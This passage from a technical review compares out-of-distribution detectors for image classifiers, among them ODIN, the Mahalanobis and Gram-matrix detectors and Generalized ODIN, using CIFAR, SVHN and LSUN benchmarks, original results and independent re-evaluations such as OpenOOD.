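| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 77.1% (19.1%) | 77.2% (18.7%) | 77.5% (20.2%) | 67.9% (12.2%) |

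The far-OOD ranking reverses. The average AUROC over the four rows is 82.2% for the baseline, 81.9% for ODIN, 71.1% for the Mahalanobis detector and 70.8% for the Gram-matrix detector.

ODIN has one clear advantage over the baseline. When the training set is CIFAR-10 and the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN flags 9 to 13 percentage points more of the CIFAR-100 images, although its AUROC is about the same. Liang and colleagues found a similar gain on DenseNet, from 42.9% to 52.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, their gain was only 0.4 points.

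The Mahalanobis detector's results depend on the network. For both pairs, it has the highest AUROC on ResNet-34 but is not far above chance on DenseNet. It also did much worse on DenseNet (48.2%) than on ResNet-34 (81.3%) for CIFAR-10 vs cropped LSUN. The cause is unclear, but the weakness appears on pairs where resizing artifacts cannot help detection.

The Gram-matrix detector performs poorly on near-OOD images partly because of the way it combines layers. On ResNet-34, removing the normalisation raises its AUROC from 79.0% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, and from 67.8% to 75.5% on the reverse pair. Anirudh and Thiagarajan obtained 83.6% and 74.5% with their unnormalised version. Without normalisation, the wide late layers, which respond more to whole objects, dominate the total. This improves detection of near-OOD images but, as in the ablation, harms detection of far-OOD ones. On DenseNet,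 removing the normalisation makes little difference to the near-OOD results.

#### Withheld classes

The split into CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 controls even more closely for image statistics, because all the images come from one dataset. Liang and colleagues chose the classes at random. Each superclass contains five closely related classes, and the chance that the other four are withheld along with any given withheld class is about 0.1%, so nearly every withheld class is closely related to at least one training class.

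| Network | Baseline TNR95 | ODIN TNR95 | Baseline AUROC | ODIN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 15.9% | 18.9% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 19.6% | 21.7% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 17.6% | 21.6% | 76.8% | 78.1% |

On this split, ODIN improves TNR95 over the baseline by only two to four points across the three networks, compared with 27 to 38 points on resized TinyImageNet. Liang and colleagues tested no other detectors on this split, so their results don't show how the detectors based on hidden activations would compare.

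#### Why the ranking can reverse

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that the ranking of detectors depends on where the OOD points lie. They compared the softmax baseline on a linear classifier with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classified every in-distribution test point correctly.

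In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes, so the classifier is more confident about them than about familiar points. This gives the baseline an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector's is 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray training points lie near them. The baseline's AUROC is 100%, but the distance detector's is only 32.5% because the stray points make the OOD points look familiar.

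Near-OOD images plausibly resemble the second case. A wolf from CIFAR-100 shares features with the dogs in CIFAR-10, so its activations may be typical of a dog while its logits don't clearly favor "dog" over another class. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance to class means, not to individual points, so the example applies to it only loosely.

Tajwar and colleagues also compared detectors by AUROC on 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets, using ResNet-34 and a Mahalanobis detector restricted to the penultimate residual block. The image sets included celebrity faces and STL-10, whose classes are almost the same as CIFAR-10's. Without tuning on OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs and lost on four, and each beat the baseline on 14. With tuning on the OOD set, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 11 pairs and lost on five. However, six of the pairs use the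 resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files, so artifacts may have influenced these counts too.

### What SVHN tests

The resizing problem described by Tack and colleagues does not affect SVHN, but SVHN images differ from CIFAR images in more than their subject. A typical SVHN image shows a digit or two in one colour on a fairly plain background, with fewer edges and less varied texture than a photograph of a horse or a lorry. A detector might therefore flag an SVHN image because the network was not trained on house numbers, or because the image is unusually plain.

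The smoothness score favours the second explanation. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is 85.9%, only four points below the softmax baseline's 89.9% on DenseNet. The Mahalanobis detector's results on DenseNet also favour it. The detector's AUROC is 98.1% for SVHN but 58.5% for CIFAR-100, although both sets show things that are absent from CIFAR-10. If it mainly recognised new content, one would expect it to do better on CIFAR-100's new animals and vehicles.

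There is also a good case that content matters. The Gram-matrix detector reaches 99.1% on SVHN, well above what smoothness alone achieves. ODIN reaches 95.5% using the logits, the part of the network most closely tied to the classes. Poor results on CIFAR-100 do not prove that a detector is insensitive to content, because it might respond only to content very different from the training classes, and a digit is much further from every CIFAR-10 class than a wolf is from a dog.

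The two explanations are hard to separate because SVHN images differ from CIFAR images in both content and image statistics. A useful test would be to measure the detection rate on only those SVHN images whose total variation, colours and contrast match those of CIFAR images, and check whether it stays as high. None of the three original papers includes such a test. Until someone runs it, a high score on SVHN is good evidence that a detector can flag very different kinds of images, but only weakly supports the claim that it can flag unfamiliar objects in otherwise ordinary photographs.

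A detector that responds to unusual pixels is still useful. If a classifier of animal photographs received scanned documents or the output of a faulty camera, the detector would catch them. It would be less useful for normal photographs of a species missing from the training set.

*Generalized ODIN* used DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles, to separate semantic from non-semantic shifts. In Tajwar and colleagues' summary, a semantic shift changes the classes, while a non-semantic shift changes the type of image, for example from photographs of aeroplanes to sketches of them. The softmax baseline beat the Mahalanobis detector in most cases, but not on random noise. The Mahalanobis detector therefore did not do well on some changes of style, so it is too simple to describe it as sensitive to image statistics in general.

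### Sorting images by content

The benchmark also treats each dataset as wholly familiar or wholly unfamiliar, although some OOD images show things the classifier was trained to recognize. TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 both include cats, for instance. The Gram-matrix detector on DenseNet misses only 1.2% of the resized TinyImageNet images, or about 120. Each TinyImageNet class has about 50 test images, so the detector accepts the equivalent of little more than two classes. The benchmark counts every flagged cat as a success, although a detector based on image content should accept it.

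*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) therefore sorted the images by what they show. Its benchmark, SC-OOD, first moves every OOD class that matches a CIFAR class to the in-distribution side. It then filters the remaining images one by one, since many with an unrelated label also contain an object from a CIFAR class. A detector has to accept a TinyImageNet cat and flag a TinyImageNet object that CIFAR lacks, so recognising which dataset an image came from doesn't help. Anirudh and Thiagarajan add that the benchmark removes resizing artifacts.

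On this benchmark, ODIN's reported average TNR95 is 48.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The corresponding AUROCs are 82.0% and 78.0%. The energy score does about as well, with a TNR95 of 50.0% and 18.3%. The OOD images include SVHN and textures as well as near-OOD sets, so similarity to the training images doesn't fully explain the low averages.

Recent work has also changed which sets count as far-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* follows the OpenOOD benchmark, which groups TinyImageNet with the CIFAR dataset not used for training as near-OOD, because its objects are similar to CIFAR's. OpenOOD also removes 1,203 TinyImageNet images that duplicate CIFAR content. In the original comparisons, resized TinyImageNet was one of the easiest sets for the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors.

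## Independent re-evaluations under shared protocols

When independent researchers tested ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the Gram-matrix detector under one protocol, the softmax baseline often matched or beat all three, especially on near-OOD images. AUROC for the same detector on the same dataset pair can differ by more than 30 points between independent evaluations. Some of that difference comes from the test images and tuning data, and some probably comes from the software.

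### The OpenOOD protocol

In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put 35 methods from OOD detection and related fields into one code library and ran them on nine benchmarks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used ResNet-18, a shallower version of ResNet-34, and ran each method only once. Their CIFAR tests did not include SVHN.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added SVHN and averaged the results over three separately trained networks. For a CIFAR-trained network, the near-OOD sets are the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet. The far-OOD sets are SVHN, MNIST's handwritten digits, Textures (close-ups of surface patterns) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). The paper left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files because of their artifacts.

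OpenOOD v1.5 uses 1,000 CIFAR test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images to tune detectors that have hyperparameters. The TinyImageNet images come from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. Shafaei and colleagues' OD-test protocol requires a third dataset for testing, so OpenOOD v1.5 satisfies it when testing on SVHN but not on TinyImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so their false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. This rate cannot be converted to TNR95 for comparison with the older tables. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so this section mostly uses it.

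### Results on SVHN and near-OOD images

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which proposes a newer detector, lists results under the OpenOOD protocol for most of the individual datasets. Its averages match those of Zhang and colleagues. The last column averages results over CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs near-OOD |
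|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 91.5% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| ODIN | 84.6% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 74.5% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 91.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 70.7% | 58.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 66.6% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Gram | 91.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 95.6% | 51.7% |

The baseline is ahead in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions are for the Gram-matrix detector on SVHN, and one is a tie. In the other, CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, the Gram-matrix detector beats the baseline with an AUROC of 95.6%, the highest of any detector that *Neuron Activation Coverage* lists, including the one the paper proposes.

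The inventors' comparisons on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN put the detectors in nearly the opposite order, with the Gram-matrix detector first and the baseline last.

Results differ widely among the far-OOD sets that are averaged together. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector reaches 99.2% on MNIST but 52.5% on Places365, which is close to chance. This detector seems to respond mainly to image statistics, since MNIST's white digits on black look nothing like CIFAR images, while small photographs of scenes share much with them. That explanation does not work for the Gram-matrix detector, which reaches only 72.6% on MNIST, against the baseline's 92.6%, although MNIST images are even plainer than SVHN's.

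The results also vary when the network is retrained. Across the three training runs, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is 0.4 points for the baseline and 4.5 for the Gram-matrix detector. For the one-layer Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, it is 6.4. Many of the differences between detectors in the original tables were smaller than that.

### Why the rankings changed

The test images, tuning data and software all changed between the detectors' original papers and OpenOOD. Kim, Lee and Chung's 2022 evaluation, *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?*, helps separate the effects of these changes. They also used ResNet-18, but tuned ODIN and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector as the original papers did, on images from each OOD set. They tested on both the usual resized files and the corrected ones. The table gives their AUROCs.

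| Training set | OOD set | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.4% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 93.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, corrected | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 83.4% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 82.3% | 92.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
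| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, corrected | 73.1% | 74.0% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 79.5% | 62.6% | 68.8% |

The test images account for part of the reversal. The Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors lead the baseline by at least six points on the resized LSUN files but trail it on the corrected files, with the same classifier and tuning procedure. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, switching from the resized to the corrected files lowers the Mahalanobis detector's score by 31 points, the Gram-matrix detector's by 35, ODIN's by 18 and the baseline's by nine. Anirudh and Thiagarajan had found the same kind of loss for the Gram-matrix detector. Part of the loss here may come from the different photographs in the corrected set.

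At the 95% threshold, ODIN has an advantage that does not appear in its AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it flags 58.8% of the corrected LSUN images, compared with 46.2% for the baseline, 40.9% for Mahalanobis and 32.8% for Gram.

#### Gaps that the test images cannot explain

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is 99.6% in Kim and colleagues' evaluation and 66.6% in the other, although both use the same SVHN dataset. Kim and colleagues tuned the detector on SVHN images, which is an obvious advantage but unlikely to explain a 33-point gap. In a separate comparison, apparently tuned on substitute outliers, they report 98.0% for the same detector and datasets.

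Another possible cause is that OpenOOD combines the layers differently from Lee and colleagues, or leaves out the most useful one. In OpenOOD's results, the multi-layer detector reaches only 59.6% on TinyImageNet, even though it was tuned on outliers from other TinyImageNet classes, while the one-layer version reaches 84.8%. A regression fitted to those outliers should have put most of the weight on the layer used by the one-layer version, if that layer was among its inputs.

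The case is stronger for the Gram-matrix detector, which uses no outliers for tuning. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is 81.0% in one evaluation and 58.3% in the other, while the baseline's differs by less than a point. The training recipes differ, but such a large gap for one detector suggests a difference in its implementation, perhaps in which layers the software reads. The OpenOOD figure is also well below anything Sastry and Oore found, although the detector is weak on this pair in all the evaluations.

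Such results can differ substantially between versions of the same benchmark. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on near-OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, rose from 66.5% in the 2022 version of OpenOOD to 84.2% in v1.5, where the standard deviation over three runs was 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues mention that v1.5 fixes implementation bugs, but they don't say in the paper which detectors the bugs affected.

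#### ODIN on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN

ODIN has been independently tested on CIFAR and SVHN more often than the other two detectors. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeated the test to check its implementations before moving to medical images, and *DAVIS* (2026) compares a new detector with ODIN.

| Evaluation | Network | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 89.9% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
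| *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 93.9% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Tajwar and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% (one layer) |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.4% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 84.6% | 91.2% (one layer) |
| *DAVIS* | ResNet | 92.4% | 94.7% | – |

ODIN beats the baseline in five of the six evaluations, by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Two other papers also report high AUROCs for ODIN on this pair, 95.6% on a ResNet-18 in *From Global to Local* (2023) and 94.6% on a DenseNet in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023).

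OpenOOD is the exception. The lack of SVHN images for tuning does not explain its result, because Tajwar and colleagues used none either. They fixed the temperature at 1000 and the perturbation at zero, and ODIN still did slightly better than the baseline. In OpenOOD, ODIN also trails the baseline by five points on TinyImageNet, which supplied the outliers used for tuning. A search that included the baseline's settings could have avoided that loss.

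*ARES* (2025) reports an AUROC of 84.5% for ODIN on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, about as low as OpenOOD's figure. Its ODIN results for SVHN, Textures and Places365 are all within 0.2 points of OpenOOD's, so the two sets of results probably share software or trained networks and count as one piece of evidence.

The Wide ResNet evaluation also measured ODIN's two components separately. Temperature scaling alone gave 95.1% and the perturbation alone gave 96.8%, slightly more than both together. In Liang and colleagues' results on resized TinyImageNet, temperature scaling had contributed more than the perturbation.

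Results on CIFAR-100 have also been hard to reproduce. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that its ODIN runs fell short of Lee and colleagues' figures. On resized LSUN and TinyImageNet, those figures were already lower than those in the original ODIN paper.

### Sixteen pairs and a tenth of the training data

Tajwar and colleagues found that no detector was best on all 16 of their dataset pairs. Without OOD images for tuning, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the classifier was trained on the full training set, but on only three when it was trained on a tenth of the images. For the smaller set, the researchers used the first tenth of the images in each class (500 per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100), and they averaged the results over three runs.

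The table gives AUROCs for some of the pairs, first with all the training images and then with a tenth.

| Pair | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 95.0% → 60.5% | 95.7% → 55.5% | 95.1% → 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 90.0% → 74.7% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 93.1% → 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.7% → 77.8% | 85.6% → 79.0% | 89.7% → 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 80.7% → 55.8% | 81.2% → 52.8% | 88.1% → 82.3% |
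| CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 82.7% → 66.1% | 84.7% → 68.4% | 86.9% → 50.9% |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 95.5% → 92.4% | 95.9% → 93.2% | 96.3% → 92.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 88.4% → 77.2% | 88.5% → 77.8% | 89.9% → 77.6% |

The win counts exaggerate the change. With a tenth of the data, ODIN beats the Mahalanobis detector on 13 dataset pairs and loses on three, but their average AUROCs differ by only 0.2 points. Six of ODIN's wins come from networks trained on SVHN, where its lead is at most 1.2 points. Two of the Mahalanobis detector's three wins are on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, where it leads by about 30 points or more.

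Giving the detectors OOD images for tuning closes those two gaps. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with a tenth of the training data, ODIN's AUROC rises from 55.5% to 93.5%, and the Mahalanobis detector's from 89.7% to 93.4%. ODIN then does better on ten pairs and worse on six. But its settings do not carry over between training-set sizes. On CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, the best ε was 0.01 with all the training images and 0.1 with a tenth of them, and each value worked very poorly in the other case.

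#### Does the Mahalanobis detector need many training images?

Tajwar and colleagues tested a different version of the detector from Lee and colleagues, using only one layer and no outliers or perturbation in their main comparison. The fall from 12 wins to three therefore does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' claim that their detector remains effective with small training sets.

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the full method with equally few training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 randomly chosen images from each CIFAR-10 class, the same number as in Tajwar and colleagues' experiment, and tuned the multi-layer detector on each OOD set. The table gives this detector's AUROC with all the training images and with a tenth of them. For the other detectors, it gives the AUROC with a tenth.

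| OOD set | Mahalanobis, all images | Mahalanobis, a tenth | Baseline, a tenth | ODIN, a tenth | Gram, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.6% | 98.3% | 71.2% | 88.5% | 97.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.6% | 97.1% | 78.1% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.4% | 95.5% | 72.7% | 85.3% | 97.2% |
| LSUN, corrected | 87.9% | 52.3% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 68.1% |
| TinyImageNet, corrected | 89.1% | 63.5% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 70.9% |
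| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 62.3% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 67.3% |

Lee and colleagues' claim holds on SVHN and the resized sets, where the detector loses at most four points, but not on the other three sets, where it loses at least 25 points and falls below the baseline. Even the one-layer version loses only about six points when separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. So the detector needs few training images to recognise house numbers or resizing artifacts, but many more to recognise unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

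Tajwar and colleagues attribute the loss to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. Results from their own detector, POD, support this explanation. POD averages the Euclidean distances to 20 training images from each class and uses no covariance matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis detector on only four pairs with all the data, but on ten pairs with a tenth of the data.

Other results suggest that the covariance is only part of the problem. A tenth of SVHN is about 7,300 images, not many more than the 5,000 in a tenth of CIFAR-10. Yet on networks trained on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector loses only about four points, little more than the baseline does. Tajwar and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the reduced sets, which lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.3% to 37.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.1% to 92.0% on SVHN. A network that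 has nearly memorised a small training set may also place new images of the same classes far from the class means, and the detector would then score them as unfamiliar. Training the network on all the images and estimating only the covariance from a tenth would separate these causes, but neither group did this.

### How the classifier's training affects the detectors

All three detectors' results depend on how the classifier was trained. Kim and colleagues ran over 7,000 detection tests, changing one training or design choice at a time.

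The best weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) differs between detectors. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors worked best at 0.0005 and the baseline at 0.0001, while ODIN improved as the penalty shrank further. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0005 for every network, which may have put ODIN at a disadvantage, but Kim and colleagues used the same value in their main table and found no comparable loss.

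Some choices that help classification can harm detection. Label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards targets slightly below full certainty, reduced ODIN's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against corrected LSUN from 90.2% to 76.5%. Deeper ResNets did not generally improve detection, and the baseline and ODIN worked best on the shallowest one. The Gram-matrix detector needed too much memory for the 50-layer and 101-layer versions.

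The Gram-matrix detector's performance also depends heavily on the network's activation function. Kim and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 50% when they replaced ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with any of three alternatives. They think the negative values these functions let through make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to distinguish. Many newer networks use activation functions other than ReLU, so a developer would need to check for this loss before using the detector on one.

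They also tried tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on altered in-distribution images instead of real outliers. For ODIN, rotated images worked best on the corrected sets, sometimes better than images from the OOD set itself. For the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-100 as the training set, rotated, patch-shuffled and adversarial images all failed to give usable results on the corrected sets.

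### Standing against newer detectors

OpenOOD v1.5 compares 20 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector ranks tenth on near-OOD images and ninth on far-OOD images. On both, ODIN ranks eleventh, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector seventeenth and the Gram-matrix detector eighteenth. The low ranks of the last two depend on implementations that probably understate their performance, as the comparison with Kim and colleagues shows.

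Two simple newer methods, KNN and ViM, do better. KNN, a nearest-neighbour detector, has average AUROCs of 90.6% on near-OOD images and 93.0% on far-OOD images. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the main directions of the training features, has 88.7% and 93.5%. The softmax baseline has 88.0% and 90.7%, so in seven years such detectors had improved on it by less than three points in either group. Methods that change the training gain more. LogitNorm, which trains the network on logits scaled to a fixed length, reaches 92.3% and 96.7%.

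KNN is also fast. In Yang and colleagues' timings on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which include any preparation but not classifier training, the baseline took 77 seconds, KNN 85, the Gram-matrix detector 234, ODIN 267 and the Mahalanobis detector 1,113. ODIN took about three and a half times as long as the baseline, which is consistent with its extra passes through the network.

Researchers still use the older detectors as reference points. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, includes ODIN and both versions of the Mahalanobis detector. In *DAVIS*, ODIN averages 95.2% over six OOD sets for a network trained on CIFAR-10, against 91.2% for the baseline. It leads by about five points on each of the three sets that Liang and colleagues also used (iSUN and two versions of LSUN), but by only two to four on SVHN, Textures and Places365. *ARES*, which trains the network with synthetic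 outliers, reports an average of 98.1% over five sets, against 89.2% for ODIN.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that deliberately altered inputs can easily defeat existing OOD detectors.

The Mahalanobis detector is the most promising of the three on newer networks. *Neuron Activation Coverage* gives results for two classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. With a ResNet-50, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector reaches an AUROC of 63.7% on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals and 69.3% on OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs. With a vision transformer, it reaches 96.0% on iNaturalist and 92.4% on OpenImage-O, the highest OpenImage-O score of any detector in the comparison. On Textures, it scores about 90% with either network. Its low rank on CIFAR therefore reflects the features of a small ResNet as well as the method, consistent with Müller and Hein's finding that the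 distance works better on some networks' features than on others.

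## Experiments that alter the score or the network

Changing one part of a detector, or the classifier it runs on, helps show what its results depend on. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the Mahalanobis distance works just as well without the features that matter most for classification. On the near-OOD pairs, changing the network can affect the results much more than changing the score.

### ODIN with a divided output layer

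ODIN divides every image's logits by the same temperature. *Generalized ODIN* instead trains the network to compute a separate divisor for each image. The logit of class i becomes

$$f_i(x)=\frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)},$$

where $h_i$ measures how well the image's penultimate features fit class i, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that all classes share. Training applies the usual softmax loss to the quotient. The detector then ignores the quotient and uses either the highest $h_i$ or g as its score.

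The idea comes from conditional probability. If d means "the image is in-distribution", a softmax classifier estimates

$$P(i\mid d,x)=\frac{P(i,d\mid x)}{P(d\mid x)}.$$

For an unfamiliar image, the numerator might be 0.09 and the denominator 0.1. Both are low, but dividing them gives a classifier confidence of 90%. If h behaved like the numerator and g like the denominator, a low value of either would indicate that the image was unusual. Training does not guarantee this, because the network sees no OOD images and the loss depends only on h/g.

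The paper tries three versions of h: the ordinary weighted sum of features, the negative squared distance from the features to a learned class centre, and the cosine of the angle between the features and a class vector. The table gives the TNR95 of the cosine version and three other detectors, averaged over three trained networks. None of the detectors used outliers for tuning. ODIN's temperature was 1000, and the Mahalanobis detector gave every layer the same weight. The LSUN images are the cropped ones, which have no resizing artifacts.

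| Network | Pair | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 40.5% | 48.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 51.8% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 18.9% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 23.0% | 53.0% | 31.6% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 44.5% | 29.7% | 46.2% | 89.5% |
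| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 59.9% | 50.9% | 53.6% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 16.6% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 21.9% | 34.8% | 27.7% | 65.7% |

Generalized ODIN leads in every row, usually by more than 20 points. According to the paper, a Mahalanobis detector tuned on each OOD set does "slightly better" on ResNet-34. The difference is more than slight on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, where Lee and colleagues' tuned detector reached 91.9%.

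The divided layer accounts for most of the gain on SVHN. With no input perturbation, the weighted-sum version raises the AUROC on ResNet-34 from 87.7% to 98.3% for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and from 75.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. However, the comparison also changes the type of score, which alone may explain some of the gain. The undivided network's figures are identical to the softmax baseline's, so its score seems to be a probability, whereas $h_i$ is a raw value that keeps the overall level that softmax discards.

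In the cosine version, the divisor also lets the network fit its labels properly. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a divisor the top probability could never exceed 45% with ten classes or 7% with a hundred. The cosine version's AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN is 60.0% without the divisor and 93.6% with it.

The results for g alone are also evidence against interpreting it as the probability that an image is in-distribution. In the weighted-sum version, g alone reaches an AUROC of 99.3% on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 46.0% on CIFAR-100 vs resized LSUN, which is worse than chance. Heavy dropout, which randomly removes features during training, raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs resized LSUN to 76.8%, so overfitting may partly explain the low score.

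On DomainNet, the new layer improves detection of images in a new style but worsens detection of images from new classes. The training set is photographs of 173 classes. For sketches of those same classes, the cosine version's AUROC is 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for the baseline. For photographs of new classes, it is 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for the baseline.

### Choosing the perturbation from familiar images

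ODIN's inventors chose the perturbation size ε that best separated in-distribution from OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* chooses the one that raises the scores of held-out in-distribution images V the most:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in V}S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon).$$

The search covers six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, each double the one before. Halving the chosen value guards against a step that is too large.

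To first order, the score rises in proportion to ε, so the sum grows until that approximation fails. The rule therefore selects roughly the largest step that still raises the scores of in-distribution images. It relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the same step raises the scores of OOD images less, and it provides no way to check whether this is true for a given network.

With ordinary ODIN, the rule works well on some pairs and badly on others. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100 vs resized LSUN, ODIN flags 64.0% of the OOD images, more than either earlier paper reported after tuning on LSUN. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it flags only 59.2%, compared with 96.2% after tuning. On ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, its AUROC is 63.9%, far below the baseline's 87.7%. The fixed temperature probably didn't cause this low score, because Tajwar and colleagues also used a temperature of 1000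 on that pair, without perturbation, and ODIN slightly beat the baseline.

The step may be too large for CIFAR-10. The smallest value in the search is 0.0025, while the best values Liang and colleagues found on photographs were 0 to 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0018 to 0.0038 for CIFAR-100. This explanation assumes that both groups scaled pixel values the same way.

Generalized ODIN depends much less on the perturbation. For the cosine version on ResNet-34, adding the perturbation lowers the AUROC from 98.6% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and raises it from 92.0% to 96.1% on CIFAR-100 vs resized LSUN.

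### The Mahalanobis distance without class information

Lee and colleagues derived their detector from a classifier, which suggests that the detector measures how well an image fits a class. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by splitting the last-layer features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary, ordered from most variance to least. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per component, so they could leave out some terms.

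One experiment compared the first nine components, which hold about 70% of the variance, with the other 503. Another tested a distance that ignores the class labels by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training images and measuring the distance from their overall mean.

| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC, distance to nearest class | AUROC, class-free distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
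| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% | – |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The first nine components classify the images as accurately as all 512, but they detect SVHN less well than the other 503, which are almost useless for classification. The class-free column is the cleaner test because it uses the same components as the accuracy column. For the distance to the nearest class, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class mean before finding the components, so the first nine are not quite the same directions as in the class-free column.

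Ignoring the labels makes little difference in the full detector either. With several layers and input perturbation, its AUROC on this pair is 99.1% with or without them. The detector therefore identifies SVHN images mostly by their unusual values in directions where CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, and its success on SVHN does not depend on the Gaussian model of each class.

Class information can still make the detector more reliable when the outliers used for tuning differ from the test images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and layer weights tuned on LSUN, the original detector scores 97.9% on SVHN, while the version without class information scores 78.8%.

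### Combining the distance with ODIN

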